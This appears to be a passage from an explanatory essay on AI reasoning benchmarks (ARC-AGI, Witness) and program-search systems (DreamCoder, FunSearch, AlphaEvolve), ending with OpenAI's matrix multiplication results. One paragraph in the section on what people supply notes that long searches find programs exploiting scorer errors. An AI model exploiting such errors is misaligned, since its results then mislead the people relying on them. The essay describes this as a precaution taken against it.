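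These systems show that a puzzle's own examples can replace much prior learning. However, their designers supplied some knowledge of grids, and none of the three came close to solving ARC-AGI-2.

Four teams passed 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the 2026 competition, whose results came out on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model won with 91.25 percent, up from 24.03 the year before. The winning team confirms the score and the number of teams in its announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). According to the team, the system used open-source AI to infer the rules from a few examples without internet access, but the announcement doesn't describe the method further. Faisal attributes the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test.

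More is known about Tufa Labs, which came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the contest for ARC-AGI-3, a newer version made of small games. ARC Prize (2026) describes an earlier version of the team's ARC-AGI-3 agent, which won an interim prize for entries submitted by the end of June. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights worked in a live Python session that held the game's state as variables. It repeatedly reasoned, ran some code, made a move and looked at what had changed. The team found that tools it had written for the model made the results worse, and the model did better when it improvised its own. The final version may differ, since teams could keep improving their entries after June.

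### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, the solver plays unfamiliar games on a grid, one move at a time. Nobody tells it the rules, the goal or what the controls do. It has to experiment to work out how the game works and plan a way to win. The foundation chose the games so that people can solve all of them without training.

The Decoder describes each level's efficiency score as the square of the ratio between a human player's number of actions and the AI's. A model that takes 40 actions where the human reference is 20 gets 25 percent for that level, and one that takes 200 gets 1 percent. A model with a very low total may therefore still have solved several levels through long, aimless exploration.

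Leading models scored below 1 percent in the first weeks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize examined 160 of their games, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes some of the mistakes. In one game, the player must turn a bucket to the right angle and then dip it to reproduce a picture. Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth move that one control turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two into a solution.

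GPT-5.5 made a different mistake. It mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, an old arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks. The models repeatedly treated new games as familiar ones, such as Tetris and Pong, and wasted their moves on the wrong rules. One would expect these failures from Chollet's database, which fetches the stored program closest to its input. They also show how a larger store can do harm if nothing checks whether the retrieved program fits.

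Scores rose quickly after that. The table shows them in percent. Those in the first column were measured with ARC Prize's standard test software, and those in the second with software that uses features offered by the model's developer.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard | Developer's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
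| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |

The December figures come from Faisal's report. OpenAI produced the 38.3 percent figure itself and explained the difference in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. In the standard test at the time, the model lost its reasoning after every action. OpenAI let it keep that reasoning and, when the record became too long, summarised old material instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol with these settings solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first under the standard test.

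The standard test has since allowed models to carry forward notes they choose to keep, but in September ARC Prize still found a 37-point gap for GPT-6 Astra. The model's weights were the same in both columns, so the additional points came from letting it keep and build on its own work, not from a larger store of programs. For a game, that work includes the rules the model has discovered so far, which amount to a program written during play.

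GPT-6 Astra also scored higher when it reasoned more before each move. On the standard test, its score rose from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort, and the total cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because it needed fewer moves. The model recorded how each game worked as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan ahead. On 96 percent of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person the foundation had tested.

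Chollet said in 2024 that he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting to tasks that were truly new relative to its training data. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 come close to providing such cases, but it is still unsettled how new the games were.

### Did similar training tasks enlarge the store?

The rival explanation for high scores is that developers stocked the store with programs for ARC-like puzzles through training. They could have trained their models on public tasks, on artificial tasks made to resemble them, or on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. New puzzles would then be close to old ones, and high scores would reflect the store's better coverage rather than a better ability to build programs.

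There is good evidence that models have learned the original format. ARC Prize found in 2025 that a model used the right colour names for the digits in a grid, such as green for 3, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model must have learned this from ARC material. Learning the format doesn't give a model the solution, but it does indicate which kinds of rules are likely, which helps any search.

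*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) tested Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 on public ARC tasks, using a small programming language for ARC whose publisher had supplied solutions to only half of them. The researchers gave the model five retrieved examples of those solutions and asked it to solve tasks from the other half. With five attempts at each, it wrote correct programs for 361 of 392. It could not simply have remembered the answer grids, because it had to write programs that produced them. But the result is less impressive than it sounds, because the tasks had been public for years and the model may have seen solutions in Python or explanations in English that it only had to translate.

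The same doubt applies to the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results for coding agents on these games, but warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games did. The researchers removed the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but acknowledge that a model could still recognise a game from how it looks and behaves. Results on a familiar game can be misleading. In an example from The Decoder's article on the launch, a model using one set of test software scored 97.1 percent on a game the software suited and zero on an unfamiliar one.

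Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, points to another pattern that fits the rival explanation. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90 percent on both older versions of ARC but only 7.8 percent on the new one. If models had acquired a general ability to infer rules, one might expect it to carry over better. But OpenAI's two settings raised the same model's score almost fivefold, which means that much of the shortfall came from lost working notes rather than unfamiliar games.

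Adding similar tasks does not reliably help, either. The 2025 winners trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, which got them to 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a model that averaged about 31.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 scored 29.3 percent after further training on a mixture with a quarter of its material from an artificial-task generator. Two other mixtures gave 28.5 and 28.1 percent. The researchers also trained models on nearly 96,000 artificial tasks, each in two versions. These models solved between one and three of 18 test inputs, while the starting model solved two.

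Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of two or three points could be chance. The last test was very small and left out the training on each puzzle that competition systems normally include. Even so, if only nearness to stored puzzles mattered, adding so many puzzles should have produced a visible gain. The result is more like that of the FreeCol search, in which a growing archive soon stopped supplying new fragments.

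The enlarged store may also hold general habits that a model learns by practising on thousands of games, such as changing one thing at a time, writing down what happened and abandoning a theory that fails. Although these habits are stored, they are part of what Chollet credits to the programmer. The best way to test how widely they apply is to try the same models on hidden games from a different source.

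### The Witness comparison

In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a test, based on the 2016 video game *The Witness*. The player draws a path through a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules decide which paths are valid. In the video game, for instance, a path may have to separate black squares from white ones. When the player submits a path that breaks a rule, the program highlights the cells where the rule is broken but doesn't explain the rule.

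An automated pipeline invented the rules for the 17 private test games. It independently wrote each rule as code twice and compared the two versions on every possible path. It also checked that the rule excluded some otherwise valid paths and differed from rules already in the collection. To ensure that every game could be solved, another language model then had to work out the rule from play alone. The games themselves cannot have appeared in a model's training data, though similar rules may have.

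Every game has 20 levels, and a run ends at the first level the model fails to solve. The best of 18 models, Claude Fable 5, completed 24 percent of all the levels, and GPT-6 Astra completed 23 percent. Both therefore averaged fewer than five levels per game, and the levels counted as not completed include those they never reached. Ning and colleagues also scored the first five levels of each game with ARC-AGI-3's efficiency formula, and GPT-6 Astra got 27.6.

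That is less than half of its standard score on ARC-AGI-3, but the games were not the only difference between the tests. In Witness, the models had no code tools, the human baseline came from members of the research team, and the software around the model was different. Ning and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5 with minimal software resembling ARC-AGI-3's, which allows a closer comparison. With that software, it scored 11.3 on Witness, against 30.2 on ARC-AGI-3. This gap is consistent with models having had more practice on tasks like ARC, although Witness may just be harder.

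In a further experiment, the researchers used eight public games, which were easier for the models. Opus 5 scored 59.9 without help and 63.6 with general advice about forming and testing hypotheses. When the researchers told it the rules, it scored 97.8 and solved every level they tested. Its main weakness was therefore working out the rules, since it had no trouble planning a path once it knew them. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, could not reliably use the rules even when it was given them, and its score rose only from 8.0 to 10.1.

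Both models scored much higher when they could use code. With Prime-Agent, software that lets a model write and run programs as it plays, Opus 5 rose from 30.6 to 68.1 on the private games and Qwen3.8-27B from 6.4 to 26.6. Part of this gain came from programs that submitted several paths to find out which one worked. When levels on which a program tried three or more paths at once are excluded, Opus 5 still scored 55.3 and Qwen 23.5. But when only levels where the model chose the winning moves without code are counted, Opus 5 falls to 4.4, so nearly all of its success with Prime-Agent involved programs it had written on the spot. Prime-Agent changes other things besides adding code, so code may not account for the whole gain.

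These games are unfamiliar, their rules are private, and the models' weights did not change, so the improvement is hard to attribute to stored solutions. Similarly, models that had failed to write Brainfuck programs directly succeeded once they could build and run tools.

Ning and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on 22 games whose rules did not occur in the private test. With written reasoning switched off, its score on that test rose from 2.1 to 5.4. On the public games, it improved both on new combinations of rules it had practised and on rules with entirely new parts. It also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside tests of forming and checking hypotheses, including one in which models decipher invented codes. The same training did not improve a model with 9 billion weights.

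Practice on similar games can thus help a model with new rules, as the rival explanation assumes, though the gain was small and did not come from learning a set of answers. If developers prepared their models for ARC-AGI-3 in this way, the preparation probably explains part of the rise in 2026, and the difference between ARC-AGI-3 and Witness roughly shows how much a favourable format helps. The preparation does not explain why the same weights did better when models could keep their notes or run code.

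### Chollet's position in 2026

Chollet addressed the disputed test settings in a July statement that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejected software that is made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, because a person would then have supplied part of the solution. He accepted general features that are available to any customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. By this standard, GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent and the 100 percent that Faisal reports for GPT-6.2 Astra both count as the models' own achievements.

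He was also an early reviewer of Greg Kamradt's September article for the foundation on GPT-6 Astra. Kamradt calls the model a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but not artificial general intelligence. He notes that the games are small and closed, and that the same move always has the same effect. In the article on o3, Chollet had proposed waiting to declare artificial general intelligence until nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

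The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require a new idea rather than only applying known ones. In 2024, Chollet had placed the gap much lower, between fetching a program and building one from existing pieces.

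## Systems that keep a library of programs and search over combinations

Some program synthesis systems store programs in an explicit list. Researchers can delete this list, enlarge it or fill it with random code, and count how many problems the system solves after each change. They can't run such a clean experiment on a language model, because its weights mix programs with grammar and facts.

### Crossover and the headless chicken

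Genetic programming, the method GenProg applied to faulty code, stores a population of programs and repeatedly alters the best of them. Its best-known way of making new programs is *crossover*, which moves branches between two parent programs. In the trees below, each function takes its input from the line beneath it.

```
Parent A        Parent B        Child
sum             last            sum
└ last two      └ sort          └ last two
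  └ xs            └ xs            └ sort
                                    └ xs
```

Suppose the task is again to add the two largest numbers in a list. Parent A adds the last two entries without sorting, which is right for only two of the three example lists. Parent B returns only the largest number. If crossover replaces the `xs` in A with the branch of B that sorts `xs`, the child is correct on all three lists. Each parent has three branches, counting the whole tree as one, so crossover could make nine different replacements in A, and only this one produces the right program.

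The usual argument for crossover is that good programs contain good parts, so exchanging branches between them should work better than making large random changes. In 1995, Terry Jones tested this on genetic algorithms, the broader family that includes genetic programming, by replacing one of the two parents with a randomly generated one. Jones called this headless chicken crossover, and on some problems it did at least as well as ordinary crossover.

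*Subtree Crossover* (Angeline, 1997) tested two versions of crossover on program trees in which a randomly generated program replaced one parent. The problems included interlocking spirals and sunspots, and both versions did at least as well as ordinary crossover. Angeline concluded that crossover behaves like a large random mutation restricted to material already in the population. This restriction can do harm because, if no surviving program sorts anything, a random parent can introduce sorting when ordinary crossover cannot.

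The experiment shows that a branch cut blindly from a good program helped no more than a random one, probably because a branch that helps in one place often does nothing in another. It doesn't show that a store of good programs is useless, because the other parent still came from the population and selection still kept the best children. Chellapilla (1997), in *Evolving Computer Programs without Subtree Crossover*, dropped crossover altogether and evolved programs with six kinds of mutation. Later comparisons gave mixed results, depending on the problem.

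### A library that grows by compression

DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) chooses its parts much more carefully. It starts with a small set of primitives, typically works on 100 to 200 training tasks, and repeats a cycle of three phases.

In the first phase, called waking, the system tries to solve the tasks. A neural network called the guide uses a task's examples to estimate which library functions the solution is likely to use. The system then tries whole programs, starting with the most probable, and keeps up to five that fit the examples.

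In the second phase, abstraction, the system looks for fragments it can name to make its solutions shorter. Suppose a fragment of six symbols appears in four solutions. Writing it out each time takes 24 symbols, while defining it once and using a one-symbol name four times takes 10. If the fragment appeared only once, naming it would take 7 symbols instead of 6, so it would stay out of the library.

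Programs can express the same idea in different ways, so useful fragments are often hidden. In one example, DreamCoder had found a program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number, but neither contained a ready-made fragment for applying a function to each entry. DreamCoder therefore considers other ways of writing its programs, here about 10^14 of them, using a compact data structure that represents them all without listing them. It found the shared pattern, which programmers call `map`, and added it to the library.

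The third phase, dreaming, trains the guide. A few hundred tasks aren't enough to train a neural network, so DreamCoder generates more. It assembles random programs from its library, runs them to produce example outputs, and solves the resulting problems by search. The guide then learns to predict the solutions. Half of its training tasks are generated this way and half are real. As the library improves, the generated tasks become richer.

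Over several cycles, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, used filtering to find the largest entry, and used that to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest entry, the second largest and so on. Written with these library functions, the sorting program has five function calls, and the search found it in under ten minutes. Written in the original primitives, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

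DreamCoder also learned to edit text from examples, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". Before learning, it solved 3.7 percent of 108 competition problems within ten minutes each. After training on 128 other tasks, it solved 79.6 percent. The competition supplied a handmade library for each problem, but DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them.

### Removing the library or the guide

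A library shortens programs but adds choices at each step of the search. A guide reduces those choices, so a library and a guide should each help more when used together.

On two sets of tasks, drawing pictures and planning how to build towers of blocks, the full DreamCoder system solved nearly all the test problems. Without either the library or the guide, it never solved more than 60 percent. The 2021 conference version of *DreamCoder* reports that on each of six kinds of task, the full system solved at least as many problems as the best alternative.

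Two of the alternatives resemble Chollet's database in that they added each solution to the library whole, without compressing it. One had a guide and the other did not, and neither beat the full system on any kind of task. A whole solution helps only if a later problem needs all of it, while a fragment that several solutions share has already been useful more than once.

DreamCoder also solved all 20 introductory programming exercises in about five days on 64 processors, starting with only basic operations from 1959 Lisp, an early programming language, and the ability to make functions call themselves. Along the way, it rediscovered `map` and other standard functional programming tools. These programs were new to its library, though they already appear in programming textbooks. DreamCoder's test problems were mostly small and came from the same families as its training tasks.

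The guide's training can matter even when the parts and the search stay the same. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which one network proposes the next intermediate result and another writes an operation to produce it. In one task, the system must turn [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The reference solution subtracts 2 from every number to get [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], then keeps the positive numbers and doubles them.

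A guide trained only to imitate reference solutions proposed [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] as the first step. Three of the five numbers are right, but no operation applied to each entry separately can produce this list, because it would have to turn one 1 into 0 and the other into −1. Zenkner and colleagues also trained a guide on how well the second network could act on its proposals. This guide matched the reference steps less often but solved more tasks.

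The system even solved tasks that it had failed when the researchers gave it the correct reference steps. Fewer than 2 percent of its solutions to those tasks matched the reference program, so it was finding other arrangements of the same operations that suited its abilities better than the one a person had supplied.

### FunSearch

DreamCoder's guide chooses from a list of functions, whereas FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model write the code. FunSearch therefore draws on both the model's weights and a database of programs that grows during the search. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to open problems whose solutions a computer can score.

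One was the cap set problem, where the aim is to choose as many points as possible without any three lying on a line. Each point has a fixed number of coordinates, all 0, 1 or 2, and a line that leaves one side of the grid re-enters at the other. With two coordinates there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four. With eight there are 6,561 points, and nobody knows the size of the largest cap set.

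The researchers wrote most of the program. It gives every point a priority, then goes through the points from highest priority to lowest and adds each one that creates no line. FunSearch had to write only the priority function, which at first gave every point the same value.

At each step, FunSearch takes two programs from the database, favouring short ones with high scores. It puts them in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, and asks the model for the next version. FunSearch runs the new program, scores it by the size of the cap set, and stores it if the set is valid. The database is divided into separate populations, called islands, so that one early success doesn't dominate the search. From time to time, FunSearch empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island.

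FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points with eight coordinates each, beating the previous record of 496. It also found rules for bin packing, the task of fitting items into as few containers as possible, placing each item as it arrives. On one large test, two standard rules used 4.20 and 3.90 percent more containers than the theoretical minimum. The rules from ten FunSearch runs used an average of 0.44 percent more.

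Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that results better than any previously known cannot have come from the model's training data. This is convincing for the finished programs, but their loops, comparisons and arithmetic surely appear in the training data many times. FunSearch is therefore a clear case of recombination producing something new to everyone.

In the paper's supplement, the researchers removed one component at a time and tested the system on a related problem. The task was to build a particular collection of 3,003 strings, which mathematicians can use to combine small cap sets into large ones.

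| Version | Runs that found the full collection |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 2 of 5 |
| One stored program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of several | 0 of 5 |
| No stored programs fed back to the model | 0 of 5 |
| No human-written program around the priority function | 0 of 5 |
| A smaller open model, StarCoder | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

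With only five runs, a version that really succeeds 40 percent of the time would still fail all five about 8 percent of the time. The average size of the collections is better evidence. Of the changes to the system around the model, removing the stored programs or the human-written part reduced that average the most.

The language model was also essential. The random version inserted, deleted and altered operations from a fixed list, much as genetic programming does. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 strings short of the full collection, whereas the complete system found all of it after about two million. The researchers had based the list on FunSearch's best programs, but they kept finding that it lacked something those programs used. A model trained on a large amount of code can supply such operations without a list and can, to some extent, predict where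 they fit.

The model still depended on extensive search. With eight coordinates, only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-point cap set, even though each run tested a very large number of programs.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, uses stronger models and can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions. Its loop is much like FunSearch's, but the prompts can also include test results, instructions and research papers, and the model usually edits an existing program instead of writing a new one.

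AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The method taught in school takes 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. AlphaEvolve also improved the best known methods for other matrix sizes, bringing the total to 14.

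AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods. It started from a standard optimizer, which adjusts numbers little by little to reduce an error. Over 15 rounds of changes, it replaced the optimizer with a common variant, added random noise to help the search escape dead ends, and added a penalty for values that were not whole or half numbers. Most of these are familiar techniques in machine learning. The search program thus combined known parts in a new way, and it found a new multiplication method.

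Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and improved it on about 20 percent. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central one without overlapping. The largest possible number of such spheres is called the kissing number. AlphaEvolve did worse when the researchers stopped feeding back earlier programs, gave the model less context or used weaker models.

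### How much the evolving store contributes

Such tests compare a complicated system with a copy that has parts removed. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) instead compares a complicated system with two simpler methods designed to work on their own. It uses ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, because AlphaEvolve's code is not public. One simple method asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other generates programs in rounds, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of score.

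Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and sampling in rounds did so on six. In the table, higher numbers are better. The last problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in rounds |
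|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles into a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Largest smallest triangle | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |

Sampling in rounds did nearly as well as, or better than, AlphaEvolve on the last two problems, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice in its prompts. None of the low-budget methods came close to AlphaEvolve's result on the kissing number.

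These results seem to conflict with FunSearch's, where removing the stored programs made results much worse. The models may explain the difference. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is far stronger than the model FunSearch used in 2023 and can probably write in one attempt what the older model reached through many small improvements. The comparison is also limited because the researchers could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem. It casts more doubt on elaborate ways of selecting programs than on storing them, because the better of the two simple methods also shows the model earlier programs.

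A longer search can also make up for a weaker model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that used several language models to pack circles into a square. With the standard budget, three commercial models beat AlphaEvolve's reported score of 2.93794. The much smaller gpt-oss-20B fell short but reached 2.93957 after 50 more rounds.

### When a larger library helps

A larger library reduces the work of an unguided search only if its entries shorten the programs enough, but well-chosen entries can reduce it greatly. Lin (2026), in *Recursive Formation and First-Class Reuse of Compositional Capabilities*, built a system whose store of operations on number sequences grew from 12 records to 26 and then to 38. On a series of increasingly deep tasks, the system tried 144 candidates when it could use stored combinations directly, while a version that had to rebuild its earlier combinations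 from their parts tried 16,570. However, the tasks favoured the library because each level of depth could build on combinations from the one before, so the comparison doesn't measure how often a new problem will have a suitable entry.

DreamCoder's results suggest that how library entries build on one another matters more than how many there are. Its library has layers, and functions in higher layers use functions from lower ones. The number of layers correlated strongly with the share of test problems solved (r = 0.79), while the number of entries correlated more weakly. Both correlations may partly reflect training time, because the library and the success rate both grow from cycle to cycle.

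EC2, an earlier system by some of the researchers behind DreamCoder, attempted the same introductory programming exercises, starting with the same Lisp operations. Unlike DreamCoder, it cannot rewrite programs to expose hidden patterns. It built a library of 14 functions, compared with DreamCoder's 11, but they were less general, and it failed on the harder exercises, which combine two lists entry by entry.

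Showing a language model more stored programs also brings limited gains. Two programs in FunSearch's prompts worked better than one, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond two. Maveli and colleagues added working code to prompts, but it hardly helped on average, and one model did clearly worse. Evidently, even correct code can hurt a model's performance when the model doesn't need it.

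Outside material helps most when the model lacks an idea. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) added a research step to a loop like AlphaEvolve's, so the system could draw on more than its model's existing knowledge. On a task of predicting properties of molecules, the original program scored 0.791. Evolution alone raised this to 0.797, and evolution with research raised it to 0.815. On circle packing, the score rose from 0.389 to 2.735 without research and to 2.981 with it. Circle packing is a well-studied problem, so some of the gain from research may have come from finding a published method rather than devising a better one.

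### What people supply

All of these systems depend on a scorer that a person has to provide. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve cannot work on problems that require manual experiments. Google DeepMind (2025) says its researchers could set up most of the mathematical experiments, where a computer can check the result, in a matter of hours.

A scorer must also be accurate, because a long search will find programs that score well only because of its errors. AlphaEvolve's scorer for matrix multiplication rounds every value to the nearest whole or half number before checking the method, so that a nearly correct answer cannot pass. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved a program that calculates how fast very large matrices can be multiplied, and the researchers took a similar precaution by recalculating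 its best result with exact fractions.

Gideoni and colleagues had several systems design procedures for solving competition mathematics problems with a small language model. A noisy scorer tested each procedure on only about 100 questions, counting repeats, so a mediocre procedure could get a high score by luck. The chosen procedures lost more than 10 percent in accuracy on new questions, and all did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. When the researchers retested the most promising candidates more thoroughly, independent sampling found a procedure that did about as well as taking the most common of ten answers.

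People also narrow the search. The researchers noticed that a FunSearch program for a smaller version of the string problem treated the coordinates symmetrically. They then limited the search to symmetric collections, and FunSearch found the full collection of 3,003 strings, which it had failed to find without this restriction. Novikov and colleagues got better results for some matrix sizes by putting their own ideas into AlphaEvolve's starting program. Expert hints in the prompt can have the same effect. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known circle packing in all three runs with such hints, but in only one of three without them.

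How people state a problem can matter more than which search method they use. One of AlphaEvolve's problems is to find the smallest possible value of a quantity in Fourier analysis, the study of functions as sums of waves. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the three cheaper methods reached the same figure. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions. All three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement more than ten times as large as the one achieved under the old statement. None of the systems could have made this change, because the problem statement was part of the scorer, which they were not allowed to rewrite.

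## Algorithms that AI systems have invented

AlphaEvolve's 48-step matrix method was better than any known one, so it cannot have been retrieved whole. In the autumn of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models proved that computers can multiply large matrices and large numbers, compute Fourier transforms and solve linear programs in fewer steps than any known method needed. These results don't show how much of each algorithm was new and how much came from stored parts.

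### Multiplying matrices with polynomials

Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications, because each of the four numbers in the answer is the sum of two products (Pietraho, 2022, *Fast matrix multiplication*). Strassen's 1969 method needs only seven. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the method also works on a large matrix cut into four blocks, with each block cut into four again, and so on. Saving one multiplication in eight at every level reduces the work for n-by-n matrices from about n^3 steps to about n^2.81. This power, called the exponent, can't be lower than 2, because the answer has n^2 entries.

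By 2026, researchers had lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.3712, according to Pass (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. They mostly refined a method based on an identity that Coppersmith and Winograd published in 1990. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, compared the improvement to Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which broke the world record by more than half a metre.

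The new proof starts with polynomials, because their products can be computed with few multiplications. Multiplying 1 + 2z by 3 + 4z term by term takes four multiplications, but three are enough. At z = 0, 1 and −1, the first polynomial equals 1, 3 and −1, and the second equals 3, 7 and −1. Multiplying each pair gives 3, 21 and 1, and 3 + 10z + 8z² is the only quadratic with those values at those points. In general, polynomials with a and b coefficients need only a + b − 1 multiplications instead of a × b.

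Polynomials can also represent matrices. A polynomial with a single coefficient is a number, and multiplying a number by a list of b coefficients is the simplest kind of matrix multiplication. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) shows how to build every larger matrix multiplication from multiplications of this kind.

OpenAI's model found a way to pack extra products into a polynomial multiplication. Pass generalised this step, and a tiny case of his version shows how it works. Suppose we want to multiply 3 by each of the numbers 2, 5, 4 and 7. We put the four numbers into two polynomials, using a symbol ε for a quantity that will shrink to zero:

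```
first   = 2 − 5z + 7εz
second  = 5 − 4z
```

We multiply both by 3, then multiply the second result by z and add it to the first:

```
6 − 15z + 21εz + 15z − 12z²  =  6 + 21εz − 12z²
```

The two terms with 15 cancel, leaving only 21εz between 6 and 12z². Dividing its coefficient by ε gives 21, which is 3 × 7, and the other terms give 3 × 2 and 3 × 4. The remaining product, 3 × 5, is the first coefficient of the second result, so two polynomial multiplications have produced four answers.

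At this size the method saves no multiplications, because each polynomial multiplication takes two ordinary ones. For longer polynomials, c multiplications give c + 2 products, although the product in the gap has only its middle coefficients. The method also makes half of the inputs one coefficient longer. Cancellation alone would give c + 1 products, and the extra length would undo that gain. With the product in the gap, there is a net gain once Pass repeats the step in many variables and in all three dimensions of the matrix problem.

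When c is large, each step of this exchange increases the number of products by a fraction of about 2/c and the length of the polynomials by about 3/c. The full construction applies the increase in products four times for every six times it applies the increase in length, so the exponent approaches (6 × 3)/(4 × 2), or 9/4. Pass's exact formula gives 2.367 for c = 10, slightly below the old record, and 2.261 for c = 100.

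The remaining obstacle is that all the products in the example share the factor 3, while a matrix multiplication needs many different factors. Pass encodes these factors in one polynomial that equals the first factor at 0, the second at 1, and so on.

OpenAI's proof shows that fast algorithms exist but does not give one. The model found the idea that made such a program possible, and a person, Pass, turned it into an explicit algorithm, published 24 days later. The algorithm is useless in practice because its constant factors are enormous.

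In November, OpenAI released a proof that no matrix multiplication method can have an exponent below 9/4. Kasanmascheff outlines the argument in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. It begins with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbouring entries to find repeats. If the exponent were lower, many such networks could be compressed into one that is smaller than a proved minimum. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was more surprised that any lower bound above 2 had been proved than by the value 9/4.

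### Known parts and new ones

Much of the October proof used existing methods. Strassen introduced the block-by-block method in 1969 and, in 1988, a theory for comparing multiplication problems by numerical measures. The use of a vanishing ε dates from around 1980, and Schönhage showed in 1981 how to turn a group of independent products into a bound on the exponent.

Amanov and colleagues rewrote the proof as five ingredients and four rules for combining them. Two ingredients are the elementary facts about polynomials described above. The others include a way to use the gap to get three smaller products from one large one, and a way to separate products that share a factor. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) call the separation step a central ingredient of OpenAI's proof.

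Combining these ingredients by trial and error would be hopeless, since they come in infinitely many sizes and the best combination may need very large ones. Strassen's 1988 theory turns the choice into an optimization problem with a simple solution. The theory guided the choice of ingredients here, as a neural network does in DreamCoder.

Amanov and colleagues also proved that these ingredients, combined by these rules, cannot give an exponent below 9/4. Researchers rarely know exactly how far recombining a given set of parts can go. The October ingredients turned out to be enough, since the November proof rules out a lower exponent by any method.

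In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for new methods in 38 groups of results from the October release. He used AI to read each proof and compare its main techniques with earlier work, so his verdicts are provisional. He rated the matrix proof as new for a bound on the exponent, but noted that its argument follows a template in a 2026 paper by Alman and Li that OpenAI did not cite. He labelled only one of the 38 incremental, and the others new, new combinations of known tools, or a mixture. He found no new theory as broad as the broadest that mathematicians have created.

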